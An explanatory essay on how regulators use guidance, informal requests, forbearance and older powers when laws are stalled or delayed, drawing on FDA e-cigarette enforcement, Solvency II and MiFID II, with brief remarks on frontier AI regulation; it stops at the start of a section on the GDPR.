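# How regulators use discretion when laws stall or are delayed, and what it means for oversight of frontier AI developers

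## What regulators can do while a law is stalled or delayed

Regulatory discretion is a regulator's room to choose whether, when and how to use its legal powers. All regulators have some, because no agency can inspect every firm or pursue every breach. Officials set priorities, write letters, give speeches and let some violations pass. Their choices matter more when the law for an activity is not yet in force, since they must rely on the powers they already hold. This is usually the case for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they release new models every few months and a statute can take years.

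A law also arrives in stages. It enters into force on the day it begins to exist as law, but its duties bind only from its application date, often a year or more later. Lawmakers leave the interval so that firms can prepare and officials can write the detailed rules. Gaps come in three kinds:

- Stalled bill: no law has passed. British ministers promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, and Parliament has yet to pass any.
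- Transition: a law has passed but does not yet fully bind, or nobody can yet enforce it. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine them.
- Postponement: lawmakers move a start date they have already set. The EU put off MiFID II, its rulebook for securities trading, from January 2017 to January 2018.

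What a regulator can do depends on why the law is not yet in force. If a bill has stalled, there is no new duty to interpret or waive, so the regulator is left with persuasion and older statutes. If a law has passed but is still in its transition period, officials can interpret the text and tell firms how they mean to apply it. Postponement is more awkward because the original date stands until the legislature formally changes it, and firms may spend weeks or months under a duty that most people expect lawmakers to lift.

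### The four tools and whom they bind

Agencies have softer tools than making a full rule or suing a firm. *Regulation by Enforcement*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, lists interpretive guidance, press releases, no-action letters and speeches among them. The four that are useful while a law is stalled or delayed are guidance, informal information requests, forbearance and the use of older powers.

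Guidance is a regulator's published view of what a law requires or what the regulator expects. It does not bind firms, which must obey the statute but may do so in some other way. Departing from guidance is still risky for a firm, because the officials who wrote it also decide whom to investigate. Regulators have more freedom to depart from their own guidance, but not complete freedom. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that an authority which publishes rules for its own conduct cannot depart from them without risking a breach of equal treatment or of firms' legitimate expectations. EU financial agencies also address guidelines to national authorities, which must follow them or explain to the agency why they don't. The agency publishes any failure to comply and decides case by case whether to publish the reasons. A US agency can drop guidance as easily as it adopted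 it, but it cannot use guidance to change a binding rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires public notice and a chance to comment first.

In an informal information request, a regulator asks a firm for documents, test results or access, and the firm may refuse without legal penalty. A formal request rests on a statutory power, and a firm that refuses or answers falsely faces penalties. With an informal request, the firm can stop answering, and the regulator owes nothing in return unless it has signed an agreement. Firms cooperate because they fear what the regulator might do next or because they gain something, such as early notice of how officials interpret the law. Informal requests are weakest where firms have something to hide, because those firms have the most reason to refuse.

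Forbearance is a choice not to enforce a duty that legally applies. An official can overlook a single violation without telling anyone, or an agency can publish its enforcement priorities, which lets firms infer what it will ignore. A grace period is forbearance with a stated end date, although a legislature can also write one into the statute. A no-action letter is a written statement that a regulator will not enforce a given rule in given circumstances, or that it advises others not to. In each case the firm still has the duty, and the regulator's choice does not bind other enforcers or private plaintiffs. The regulator can also normally change its mind, although a court may limit this if it thinks the firm was entitled to expect otherwise.

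Regulators can use older powers by applying a statute that lawmakers wrote with something else in mind. The statute is fully binding on firms, including its penalties, but the regulator can act only within the limits of its text. In 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes to minors under its general food and drug statute. The statute did not mention tobacco, and the FDA had told the public for decades that tobacco lay outside its remit. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000. Its opinion called tobacco "perhaps the single most significant threat to public health in the United States", but the seriousness of the problem did not expand the FDA's authority. Congress gave the FDA express authority over tobacco in 2009.

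### The EU: an agency cannot suspend a law

An EU regulation is binding in full from its application date, and only the legislators who set that date can change it, unless they have delegated that power. An agency that thinks the date is unworkable cannot suspend the law. But national authorities do most of the enforcement and can still choose which cases to prioritize. On that basis, France's highest administrative court accepted a grace period on cookie consent in 2019.

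The problem became acute in finance because EU financial law has two levels. Parliament and Council adopt the main act ("Level 1"), and the Commission then adopts the detailed standards ("Level 2"), usually from a draft by one of three agencies. These are the European Banking Authority, its counterpart for insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which the European Union established through *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010). When Level 2 is late, firms have legal duties whose details are not yet settled. In 2019, Regulation (EU) 2019/2175 amended the three agencies' founding regulations to give each agency the power to issue no-action letters (Article 9a of the securities and insurance regulations and Article 9c of the banking one).

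The power has narrow triggers. The agency may act only in exceptional circumstances, where applying an act is liable to raise significant issues for one of three reasons:

- a provision may directly conflict with another relevant act;
- the delegated or implementing acts that should complete the law are missing, which leaves legitimate doubt about its legal consequences or proper application;
- the agency's own guidelines are missing, which causes practical difficulties.

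A separate paragraph covers significant exceptional issues that touch market confidence, customer or investor protection, orderly markets or financial stability.

The agency sends the national authorities and the Commission a detailed written account of the problem. If the cause is a conflict or a missing act, it also publishes an opinion for the Commission on the remedy, either a new legislative proposal or delegated act, and on how urgent the matter is. Until the remedy is in place, it may issue opinions on specific provisions so that supervisors across the EU treat them alike. The three European Supervisory Authorities used this process jointly for an exemption for equity options from bilateral margining, the exchange of collateral between two trading parties. They considered the matter urgent because the Commission needed their view on what to do and supervisors needed a common approach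 in the meantime.

A no-action letter gives firms less protection in the EU than in the US. In the US, the letter normally comes from the body that would otherwise take action against the firm. In the EU, it goes to other public bodies. ESMA, for example, addressed its letter on new disclosure duties for financial benchmarks to the competent national authorities. Those authorities may follow the advice or not, and the firm's duty stays in force either way. The European Banking Authority (2025) could likewise only recommend flexibility to national supervisors in its letter on disclosures about environmental and social risk.

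PensionsEurope and AEIP, two associations of pension institutions, asked for a no-action letter on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on the reliability of financial firms' computer systems, because their members could not finish renegotiating contracts with technology suppliers while detailed rules were missing. ISDA (2026), the trade body for derivatives, would go further. It proposes writing into EU law that duties in the main legislation (Level 1) apply only once the detailed rules (Level 2) are final and firms have had time to implement them. It also wants to bring the Commission into the no-action process. Both requests come from groups whose members gain from later deadlines. ISDA's sequencing proposal would remove much of the need for forbearance, but anyone able to delay the detailed rules could then delay the law itself.

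Controlling regulators' use of informal tools is also a problem. *Shadow Rulemaking*, an article on EU agencies' no-action letters and published Q&As, examines which procedures beforehand and which review afterwards would preserve the benefits of these tools and curb their excesses. A court has little to annul in a non-binding opinion, even when every supervisor follows it.

### The US: *Heckler v. Chaney* and its exception

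In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading American case, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the FDA to act against the use of the drugs for executions, which they said violated the federal food and drug statute. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. The Court reasoned that an agency must judge whether a violation has occurred, whether it would win, and whether its resources would do more good elsewhere, and that agencies are better placed than judges to weigh these questions. It also compared the choice to a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

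The presumption can be overcome. If Congress has laid down guidelines for how an agency must use its enforcement powers, a court can hold the agency to them. In a footnote, the Court also left room for a different result where an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its statutory responsibilities. Lower courts have since distinguished declining to enforce a duty from removing it. In 2018 the federal workplace safety agency told employers that they needed to file only one of the three injury forms its rule required, and that it would not accept the other two. A judge in Washington allowed a challenge to proceed because the agency appeared to have suspended the rule itself, so that employers would no longer be breaking the law by withholding those two forms.

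### E-cigarettes: a court strikes forbearance down

In *American Academy of Pediatrics v. FDA* (2019), the federal district court in Maryland applied these ideas to a regulator that had delayed a whole statutory regime. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 bars any new tobacco product (one not on the US market on 15 February 2007) until the FDA authorises it. The maker must show that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health, considering both the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start. The FDA must rule within 180 days. Congress applied the Act immediately to cigarettes and three other product types, and let the FDA add others by rule. The FDA added e-cigarettes, cigars and the rest in a rule of 10 May 2016. When the rule took effect on 8 August, about 25,000 products came under the Act.

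Newly regulated tobacco products already on sale without authorisation became unlawful immediately, so the FDA announced that it would not enforce against them for a limited time. The health groups that later sued accepted that it could allow some such period. In its rule, the FDA explained that it had set an end date because it had "determined that exercising enforcement discretion indefinitely" could expose young people to tobacco-related disease. Fifteen months later, it dropped the end date.

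| Who set the schedule | Full e-cigarette applications due | Protection during FDA review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA rule, May 2016 | August 2018 | 12 months |
| FDA guidance, May 2017 | 8 November 2018 | until 8 November 2019 |
| FDA guidance, August 2017 | 2022 | until the FDA decided, without limit |
| Court order, July 2019 | May 2020 | up to one year from application |
| Court order, April 2020 | 9 September 2020 | up to one year from application |

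The FDA issued the August 2017 guidance without inviting public comment. It wanted time to write regulations and product standards, and it hoped that e-cigarettes would help adults move off cigarettes. Meanwhile, in the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days was 11.3 per cent in 2016 and 11.7 per cent in 2017, then rose to 20.8 per cent in 2018 and 27.5 per cent in 2019. In March 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, spoke of an "epidemic-level rise".

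Health groups argue in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a newer case, that the guidance contributed to the rise in high-school users. The dates only partly support this. Officials were already reporting the jump of more than 75 per cent in October 2018, and under the schedule that the guidance replaced, makers had until 8 November 2018 to file, so the same products would have been on sale with the same protection throughout the first surge. During those months the guidance could have mattered only by changing companies' expectations, since a company that may sell until 2022 has more reason to spend on winning customers than one that must file within fifteen months. The 2019 figure is better evidence against the FDA, because by then products without an application would have lost their protection under the old schedule.

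Even so, it is hard to tell how much the policy contributed to the surge in teenage use, because it covered the whole country at once and left no comparison group. The surge also coincided with the spread of a single brand, Juul. Teenage use changes for reasons unrelated to product review, too; it had fallen from 16.0 per cent to 11.3 per cent between 2015 and 2016. The later decline, to 19.6 per cent in 2020, is just as hard to explain, because Congress had raised the minimum purchase age to 21, an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened users, and the FDA had begun to act against flavoured cartridges. The firmer criticism is that the FDA and the public knew less about the products when use took off, because makers had not had to submit applications with data on contents and health effects.

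On 15 May 2019, Judge Paul Grimm held that the FDA had exceeded its authority by excusing every maker of an existing product for years. The FDA relied on *Chaney*, but Grimm distinguished that case because its food and drug provisions let officials choose whether to act, whereas the Tobacco Control Act says that the FDA "shall" rule on each application within 180 days and that nobody may sell beforehand. Congress had also written a grace period for the four original product types and none for products added later. Grimm noted that the FDA had not weighed one violation against another, and compared its policy to announcing that prosecutors would indict no one for a certain crime for a while. He held separately that a change of this size needed notice and comment. The guidance included a standard disclaimer that it bound nobody, but this did not save it because its practical effect was to lift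 the statute's deadlines.

Every earlier deadline had passed, so Grimm then had to choose a remedy. Courts ordinarily send such a matter back to the agency, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 12 July 2019 found the circumstances extraordinary enough for the court to set dates itself. The health groups asked for applications within 120 days. The FDA preferred to choose its own course but offered ten months as a fallback, warning that a shorter deadline would abruptly empty the market and send former smokers back to cigarettes. Grimm accepted the ten months and limited review to one year. He faulted the industry, which had been free to apply for years, for "a shockingly low rate of filings". After the pandemic began, the court moved the application deadline to 9 September 2020. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in part that year,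 and the appellants dropped the rest of their appeal.

The ruling constrained the FDA for some time. The agency has since refused applications for millions of products and authorised 45 e-cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. When Congress extended the Act to synthetic nicotine in 2022, it wrote the transition into the statute. Makers had until 14 May to apply, and from 13 July any product without authorisation was illegal, even with an application pending. In February 2023 the FDA rejected a trade association's request to hold off enforcement during review, citing the Maryland decision and saying it had no authority to give such permission.

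On 8 May 2026 the FDA reversed itself. In a six-page guidance, again issued without prior comment, it said it would generally not prioritise enforcement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed its initial checks, and would publish a list of those products. The health groups sued in the same court on 14 July. Their case is harder this time because the FDA now protects only products whose makers have applied, requires extra data for flavoured e-cigarettes, and has kept exceptions for designs that appeal to children and for unusual safety risks. But the protection again has no end date, and the 180-day limit is still in the statute.

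### Two arguments about acting informally

The FDA had a law and held off enforcing it, but officials facing a new technology often have no specific law at all. Scholars disagree about whether those officials should rely on informal pressure. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends the practice, though most legal writers treat a regulator's threats as a way round proper procedure. Wu argues that the right method depends on the state of the industry. When a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear and still changing, a binding rule may lock in a guess, while doing nothing gives up public influence as the industry takes shape. A threat takes little effort to make, and the agency can revise it. Wu accepts that the case for informality is much weaker in settled industries.

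Wu uses "threats" to mean warnings of possible agency action that aim to change behaviour. They can be private, such as a letter or a meeting, or public, such as a speech. His best-known example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their users. The FCC soon investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and settled for $15,000 in 2005.

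Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, calls the choice between a rule and inaction a false dilemma. An agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it, and the law provides for emergency rules. Brito also points out that Madison River, a small firm, paid without admitting wrongdoing, and that the FCC's authority was doubtful throughout. When the FCC tried in 2008 to enforce the same principles against Comcast, a larger company able to fight back, an appeals court threw out the order in 2010. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, finds that American courts still struggle to separate unlawful coercion from permissible persuasion, and argues for making routine contacts between officials and companies more transparent.

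Brito objects to threats on grounds of legality and fairness, while Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, argues that over time they tend to become weak defaults. Firms build on the lenient position, officials turn to other things, and it usually takes a tragedy or some other large failure to reopen the question. His main example is the FDA, which took a flexible, informal approach to computerised medical devices from the late 1980s. This closely matched what Wu recommends, but the agency kept it through a revolution in computing until it was outdated and counterproductive. A later draft by Cortez, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes the agency as only then starting to try frameworks built for software. Cortez accepts that regulators need not write permanent rules immediately and can experiment with timing rules and alternative means of enforcement,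 but he argues that any threats should be a short prelude to binding action.

Cortez cites the FCC as the agency that got this right because it turned its early threats into binding rules in 2010. But an appeals court struck down most of those rules in January 2014, and another struck down the last federal version in January 2025. The FCC's statute did not support the rules, and an agency needs a statute that does before it can turn informal pressure into law.

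The e-cigarette case fits Cortez's argument better than Wu's, though it involves forbearance and Cortez writes about threats. By 2019, so many people used the unreviewed products that the FDA could plausibly tell a judge that a quick return to the statute would do harm. It had faced the same difficulty in 2016, when the problem among teenagers was far smaller. Wu's argument is strongest where officials have no specific statute to hold off enforcing and the alternative to informal pressure may be doing nothing. American and British officials have mostly been in that position with frontier AI developers.

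## Solvency II and MiFID II: two EU financial laws that started late

EU financial regulators have mostly faced the opposite problem, in which a law is passed, firms spend money preparing for it, and then its start date moves. In the 2010s legislators postponed two large financial laws, and the agencies responsible responded differently. Solvency II, the rulebook for insurers, started more than three years late because Parliament and the member states were still arguing over its contents. MiFID II, the rulebook for securities trading, started a year late because the computer systems it relied on did not yet exist.

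### Solvency II: preparing for an unfinished law

The EU adopted Solvency II as a directive in November 2009. Under the old rules, Solvency I, an insurer's required capital depended mostly on how much business it did and hardly at all on how risky that business was. Solvency II has three "pillars": Pillar I sets the capital an insurer must hold, roughly enough to survive all but the worst year in two hundred; Pillar II covers governance and risk management; and Pillar III covers reports to supervisors and the public. A directive needs national legislation before it binds firms, and member states had until 31 October 2012 to pass it.

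In 2011, however, the Commission proposed an amending directive, Omnibus II, partly to fit Solvency II to the Lisbon Treaty and to the new European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), but it also reopened Pillar I. The hardest dispute concerned life insurers that had promised customers fixed returns for decades. Solvency II values those promises at market rates, so a fall in interest rates can wipe out much of an insurer's capital on paper, and legislators could not agree how far to soften the effect. They moved the start date to January 2014 and later to January 2016, passing a short directive each time.

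With the talks stuck, EIOPA published an opinion in December 2012 telling national supervisors that it expected them to start putting parts of the new approach in place from 1 January 2014. The agency worried that supervisors would otherwise each build their own version. Gabriel Bernardino, its chairman, told Faulkner in *Interview with Gabriel Bernardino, Chairman of EIOPA* that they were already adding to their Solvency I regimes by "picking here and there from Solvency II". If every country did this for a few more years, the common rulebook would be harder to introduce when it came. EIOPA also feared that insurers and supervisors would lose the benefit of what they had already spent on a project that Andrew Bailey, then at Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, called "vastly expensive".

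EIOPA turned the opinion into preparatory guidelines. It received more than 4,000 comments on the drafts before publishing the final versions in September 2013 (EIOPA 2013). Its founding regulation lets it issue guidelines without a mandate from legislators. The guidelines were addressed to national supervisors on a "comply or explain" basis, and each supervisor had two months to declare, for each guideline, whether it complied or intended to. Bernardino told Faulkner that there would be no penalty for declining to comply.

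When EIOPA published the final guidelines, the legal start date was still 1 January 2014. Nobody expected legislators to keep to it, so EIOPA assumed a date of 1 January 2016, which legislators adopted that December. EIOPA promised to review its reporting deadlines at the end of 2013 in case Omnibus II was delayed again.

### What insurers had to do

The guidelines covered four areas, and EIOPA phased them in so that supervisors would expect more of insurers in 2015 than in 2014.

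| Area | 2014 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Show steps towards the new standards for risk management, internal controls, audit and outsourcing | Show further progress |
| Assessment of own risks | Estimate the insurer's overall capital needs and report the result to the supervisor | For larger insurers, also test whether the insurer would continuously meet the new capital and reserve rules, and whether the standard capital formula suits its risks |
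| Reporting | Build the systems | Submit annual figures for 2014 within 22 weeks of the year's end (28 for groups), and figures for the third quarter of 2015 |
| Internal models | For insurers that wanted to calculate capital with their own model, continue preliminary talks with the supervisor | Continue the talks |

EIOPA's *Cover note for the Consultation on Guidelines on preparing for Solvency II* (2013) proposed thresholds for deciding which insurers counted as larger. Each supervisor would have to require the annual reports and the two harder risk tests from insurers making up at least 80 per cent of its national market. Smaller insurers could leave these out at first but would still have to plan for them.

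The comments changed the final text most where the guidelines depended on Pillar I. Insurers objected that they could not test themselves against capital rules that legislators had not agreed, and EIOPA's *Background information about Guidelines on preparing for Solvency II* (2013) records that the agency postponed those tests until 2015. It told actuaries to work on data and methods for the time being, not valuation. It also dropped one of two planned quarterly reports and gave insurers two more weeks for the annual one. Insurers with their own models complained that they would have to build reports on the standard formula and then discard them once supervisors approved the models. EIOPA let them agree with their supervisor how much of this reporting to submit.

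EIOPA tried to separate preparing for Solvency II from complying with it. Solvency I remained the binding law during the preparatory phase, and insurers wanted a guideline stating that the phase would lead to no enforcement measures. EIOPA (2013) declined to write one in its final report on the governance guidelines. It explained that the guidelines did not require supervisors to act if an insurer's figures showed less capital than Solvency II would demand, but that supervisors might act if the figures were of poor quality.

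Insurers in Germany still faced pressure to prepare. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, accepted every guideline. The guidelines were formally for supervisors, but *Preparatory phase for Solvency II* (BaFin, 2014) described insurers as "effectively the target audience" because BaFin would apply the guidelines in its own work. BaFin sorted them into 15 themes, planned announcements on the themes over 18 months, and wanted status reports from every insurer on most of them. It also ignored EIOPA's thresholds and expected all affected insurers to join the trial reporting in 2015, although it called this voluntary. An insurer that had clearly prepared too little could expect closer supervision.

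Part of this pressure had a firmer basis than EIOPA's guidelines, because German law already contained some of the same governance requirements and BaFin could enforce them. Insurers had a practical reason to cooperate on the rest. The governance and reporting rules would apply in full from the first day, with almost no transition, and a supervisor that had watched an insurer prepare for two years would know where to look for shortcomings.

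### How many supervisors complied, and what that meant

By February 2015 most national supervisors had replied that they complied with the guidelines, according to EIOPA's *Annual Report 2014*, which does not give the number. Three supervisors reported exceptions, all among the 39 guidelines on reporting. The Czech National Bank and Malta's authority each did not comply with two, and Luxembourg's authority did not comply with thirteen.

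These replies are limited evidence of compliance, because "comply" included "intend to comply". Most supervisors still lacked the national legislation giving them a mandate, so they relied on talks with insurers, voluntary exercises and their own non-binding guidance. The heads of the national authorities sit on the EIOPA board that adopts guidelines, so they were promising to follow a text they had voted on. The replies came from supervisors, so they do not show how many insurers were ready.

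Bernardino had promised Faulkner "a transparent process", but outsiders could see only part of it. EIOPA published which guidelines each supervisor accepted, but it kept the reasons for refusal confidential by default and did not publish the national progress reports. For example, an insurer in Luxembourg could learn that its supervisor had turned down a third of the reporting guidelines without learning why.

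### Preparation or early implementation?

The main objection was that EIOPA was applying a law before legislators had finished it. Lawyers wrote in HSF Kramer's *Solvency II an object lesson in how not to make law* (2013) that this was either legitimate preparation or "implementation by the back-door". They also doubted that guidelines without legal force could produce the consistency EIOPA wanted, and in May 2013 they still questioned whether there would ever be a new regime. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Lawyers question Eiopa's powers to soft-launch Solvency II* that legal experts disagreed over whether the agency was exceeding its powers. Others called the guidelines undemocratic because no elected body had approved them. Jarl Kure, who led the project at EIOPA, replied in *Interim measures 'not undemocratic'* that giving guidelines to supervisors was the agency's mandate.

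Kure's answer is right but incomplete. EIOPA's mandate is to make supervisors apply EU law consistently, and Solvency II did not yet apply. EIOPA could point out that the directive had been in force since January 2010, which has some consequences under EU law. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the Court of Justice held that while a directive awaits national legislation, member states must not adopt measures that would seriously compromise the result it requires. But this duty falls on states and only bars such measures, so it does not oblige an insurer to submit reports early.

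The objection is weakest for governance. Solvency II's governance standards were largely settled and overlapped with international principles for insurance supervision, so an insurer that improved its risk management in 2014 would have gained something even if legislators had abandoned the directive. The objection is stronger for reporting, because insurers had to buy software and calculate figures using capital rules that were not final. EIOPA also made its largest concessions to the industry on reporting, and the three supervisors refused to comply with that part. If the Omnibus II talks had failed, much of the spending on reporting would have been wasted, and EIOPA would have had no legal means of compensating anyone.

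Insurers who thought the agency had overstepped its powers had an uncertain route to court until 2021, when the Court of Justice decided *Fédération bancaire française v ACPR*. French banks had challenged a notice in which their supervisor declared that it complied with European Banking Authority guidelines. The Court held that nobody can bring a direct action to annul such guidelines, because they are not binding, but that a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether the agency had the power to issue them. It found that the banking agency had stayed within its powers. Under comply or explain, firms can therefore challenge a national supervisor's decision to follow a guideline.

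EIOPA had guessed correctly. Negotiators agreed on Omnibus II in November 2013, Solvency II applied from 1 January 2016, and final guidelines on governance replaced the preparatory ones that day. Insurers could phase in much of the effect on capital for old policies over 16 years, but they had no similar phase-in for governance and reporting, which they had already practised. EIOPA's *Annual Report 2013* credits the preparatory guidelines with helping to avoid "a complete standstill" in preparations. This is the agency's assessment of its own work, and comparing countries can't test it because nearly all of them took part.

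### MiFID II: moving the date by law

MiFID II regulates trading venues, brokers and other investment firms. The EU adopted it in 2014 as a directive, together with a directly binding regulation, MiFIR, and both were to apply from 3 January 2017. Legislators had settled the main text, but many of its rules cannot work without data. For example, a supervisor needs to know which bonds exist and how much they trade before it can decide which ones trade often enough for venues to publish quotes before trades take place.

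ESMA, the EU's securities agency, had to collect this data from about 300 trading venues on about 15 million financial instruments. This required a new system linking its computers with those of the venues and national authorities. The European Commission (2016) accepted that developers would have to build most of it from scratch. ESMA called for a delay in late 2015. Finextra's *European Commission confirms MiFID II delay* notes that the final technical rules for the reporting systems were still unpublished then, and firms could hardly finish their software without them. EUbusiness (2016) reported that ESMA told the Commission that neither national authorities nor market participants would have the necessary systems ready on time.

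On 10 February 2016, the Commission proposed legislation to postpone MiFID II's start by a year, to 3 January 2018, with MiFID I continuing until then. If it had kept the original date and hoped that national authorities would not enforce the new rules, firms would have been free of the old duties and under new ones that nobody enforced, because MiFID II was to repeal MiFID I on the day it started. Parliament and Council agreed to the delay in June, half a year before the original date. Firms spent about four months under a deadline that almost everyone expected legislators to lift, but they never had to break the law. In 2025, the Commission also proposed legislation to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

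Legislators postponed the whole package, including rules that needed no new database, such as those on investment advice. They reasoned that missing data would affect most of the law, because trading venues could not apply the transparency rules properly and supervisors would struggle to enforce position limits on commodity derivatives. As a result, investors waited another year for protections that firms could have introduced in 2017.

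The Commission kept the detailed rules on their original timetable and promised to adopt them "irrespective of the new date" (quoted by the futures industry's trade body, FIA, 2016). A postponement tends to make the work less urgent for everyone involved in a law, including the officials who still have to finish it. Because the Commission delayed the law's start date but not the detailed rules, firms had most of the extra year to build systems to final rules. This also avoided the weakness in ISDA's sequencing proposal.

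### One client without an identifier

Even so, firms were not ready. This time the problem was the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other organisation in financial transactions worldwide. Under MiFIR, an investment firm must report its trades to its national authority, normally by the end of the next working day, and include the LEI of any client that is a legal person. The firm may not carry out a trade that needs such a report until the client has an LEI. The industry shortened this rule to "no LEI, no trade".

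The duty fell on the broker, but the client had to obtain the code. Banks and large funds already had one, but most small companies, charities and family trusts had never needed one. In the last weeks of 2017, ESMA and the national authorities learned that many brokers would not get codes from all their clients in time. On 20 December, two weeks before the rules took effect, ESMA (2017) announced six months of relief.

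Suppose a family company with no legal entity identifier (LEI) wanted its broker to sell some shares. If it gave the order in December 2017, the broker could sell them and report the trade under MiFID I, which did not require an LEI.

Without the relief, the broker would have had to refuse the same order in January 2018. If it sold the shares anyway, the authority's system would have rejected the report for lack of an LEI. Getting an LEI the following week would not have helped, because the system also rejected any report in which the LEI was newer than the trade (ICMA, *ESMA statement to support the smooth introduction of the LEI requirements*, 2017).

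With the relief in place, the order went through in this sequence:

1. The company gives the broker the documents needed to apply for an LEI on its behalf.
2. The broker sells the shares.
3. The broker applies for the LEI immediately.
4. When the code arrives, the broker submits the report, later than the law would normally allow.
5. The authority's system accepts the report, because the authority has relaxed the check on the code's date.

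If the company first came to the broker after 2 July 2018, the original rule applied. The company needed an LEI before the broker could sell anything, and other EU brokers would also have had to turn it away without one.

The relief worked because of the condition in the first step. ESMA excused brokers from having the code in advance only if they had already collected what they needed to get it, so each trade under the relief produced an application. Unlike the FDA under its 2017 e-cigarette policy, the regulator still received its data, a little late. ESMA also let trading venues report their own LEI when an issuer outside the EU lacked one. This second relief was looser, because a venue could write to a foreign company but could not compel it to get an LEI. ESMA and the national authorities said they would watch how often venues reported their own LEI instead.

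Step five was hard to carry out in Britain, which was then still in the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, supported the relief but could not change the validation rule in its own reporting system by 3 January. It told firms to hold back the affected reports until it had made the change. For a short time, firms could lawfully make trades whose reports the FCA's system would reject. Forbearance usually requires officials only to refrain from acting, but when software enforces a rule, someone has to change the software first. The FCA did not think much was at stake, because it expected trades with missing LEIs to be a very small fraction of total volume. It still expected firms to make every effort to get a client's code before trading.

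### Coverage, and the refusal to extend

The number of LEIs worldwide roughly doubled during 2017, from just under half a million to just under a million, according to the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system. By the middle of 2018 it was about 1.2 million. These totals do not show what share of European clients or trades had a code. Most of the growth came before ESMA announced any relief, when clients believed they would be unable to trade in January without a code, which suggests that this belief prompted them to get one. If ESMA had offered the six months in the summer of 2017, many of them might well have waited.

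On 20 June 2018 ESMA announced that it would not extend the relief. It cited a significant increase in LEI coverage for both clients and issuers, and said that national authorities would move from monitoring to supervisory action. ESMA's decision was easier than the one the FDA faced in 2019, because few firms still depended on the exception and any client without an LEI could get one by filling in a form and paying a modest fee.

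ESMA's legal authority was weak. An EU regulation banned trading without an LEI, yet ESMA announced that it "will allow" firms to do so, and the agencies' no-action power dates only from 2019. The relief stayed in place because the national authorities shared the approach, and because the firms that might have sued were the ones that benefited. A private investor harmed by a missing report would have had trouble finding out about it. The case is a good argument for giving agencies an explicit no-action power, since ESMA acted sensibly but had to do so without one.

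### Lenient enforcement and missing data after the start

In September 2017 Mark Steward, the FCA's head of enforcement, told a conference of compliance officers that the regulator would act proportionately. It did not intend to take enforcement action against firms that missed some requirements at first if they could show they had taken sufficient steps to be ready by 3 January. Firms that had made little real attempt to prepare could not expect the same leniency.

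Unlike ESMA's relief, this had no end date and covered the whole of MiFID II, and firms could not know in advance whether their efforts would count as sufficient. That uncertainty is useful to a regulator, because a firm that may later have to prove its effort has to keep working and keep records, whereas a blanket exemption lets it stop.

In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million and Goldman Sachs £34.3 million for years of faulty transaction reports, but those failures fell under the previous law. Its first fine for transaction reporting under MiFIR came in January 2025, seven years after the rules took effect, when the broker Infinox paid £99,200 for failing to report some 46,000 trades made in 2022 and 2023. The gap could mean that firms had used the leniency well and supervisors corrected most errors without penalties, or that supervisors had gone from being patient to treating the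 rules as a low priority. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they see only the fines.

ESMA had its own failure in January 2018. MiFID II capped "dark" trading, in which venues match orders without publishing them first. Under certain exemptions, a single venue could handle no more than 4 per cent of all trading in a share this way over twelve months, and all venues together no more than 8 per cent. If trading passed a cap, national authorities had to suspend the exemption for that share for six months. The system relied on ESMA to calculate and publish the percentages each month.

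On 9 January 2018, less than a week after the law took effect, ESMA announced that it would delay publishing the first figures on dark trading. Venues had sent too little usable data, and its records were complete for only about 2 per cent of the instruments it expected to cover. ESMA published the figures in March, and authorities then suspended the exemptions for hundreds of shares. Until then, dark trading in those shares legally continued above the caps, because the suspensions could not begin without ESMA's figures. The delay came from missing data, and nobody had decided to be lenient. A duty that depends on a regulator's calculation has no practical effect when the regulator cannot do the calculation, and in 2015 ESMA had feared this would happen with the whole law.

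### Holding back before a repeal

In 2024 ESMA used forbearance for a rule that was due to be abolished. MiFID II required investment firms to publish a yearly report naming the five venues where they had sent most client orders and describing the quality of the results. Legislators had concluded that investors could not use these reports to make meaningful comparisons, and they agreed to abolish them as part of a wider revision. But because a directive required the reports, each member state had to change its own law, with a deadline of September 2025. Until then firms would have to keep producing the reports, starting with those due in April 2024.

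On 13 February 2024 ESMA advised national authorities not to prioritise supervisory action over the reports until all member states had made the change. Like EIOPA in 2013, ESMA was acting before the law was adopted. Parliament had approved the revision in January, but the Council did not formally adopt it until a week after ESMA's statement.

The two regulators' decisions carried different risks. EIOPA asked insurers to spend money on rules whose contents were in dispute, and insurers would have lost that money if the political process had collapsed. ESMA told supervisors to ignore one narrow duty that Parliament had voted to remove, with the member states' agreement. If the Council had unexpectedly refused, firms could have resumed the reports the following year, and investors would have gone without a document that few of them could use. Firms in countries that were slow to change their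 law depended on their supervisor's patience for longer than competitors in countries that changed theirs sooner.

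## The GDPR and cookie rules: a two-year run-up and a contested grace period

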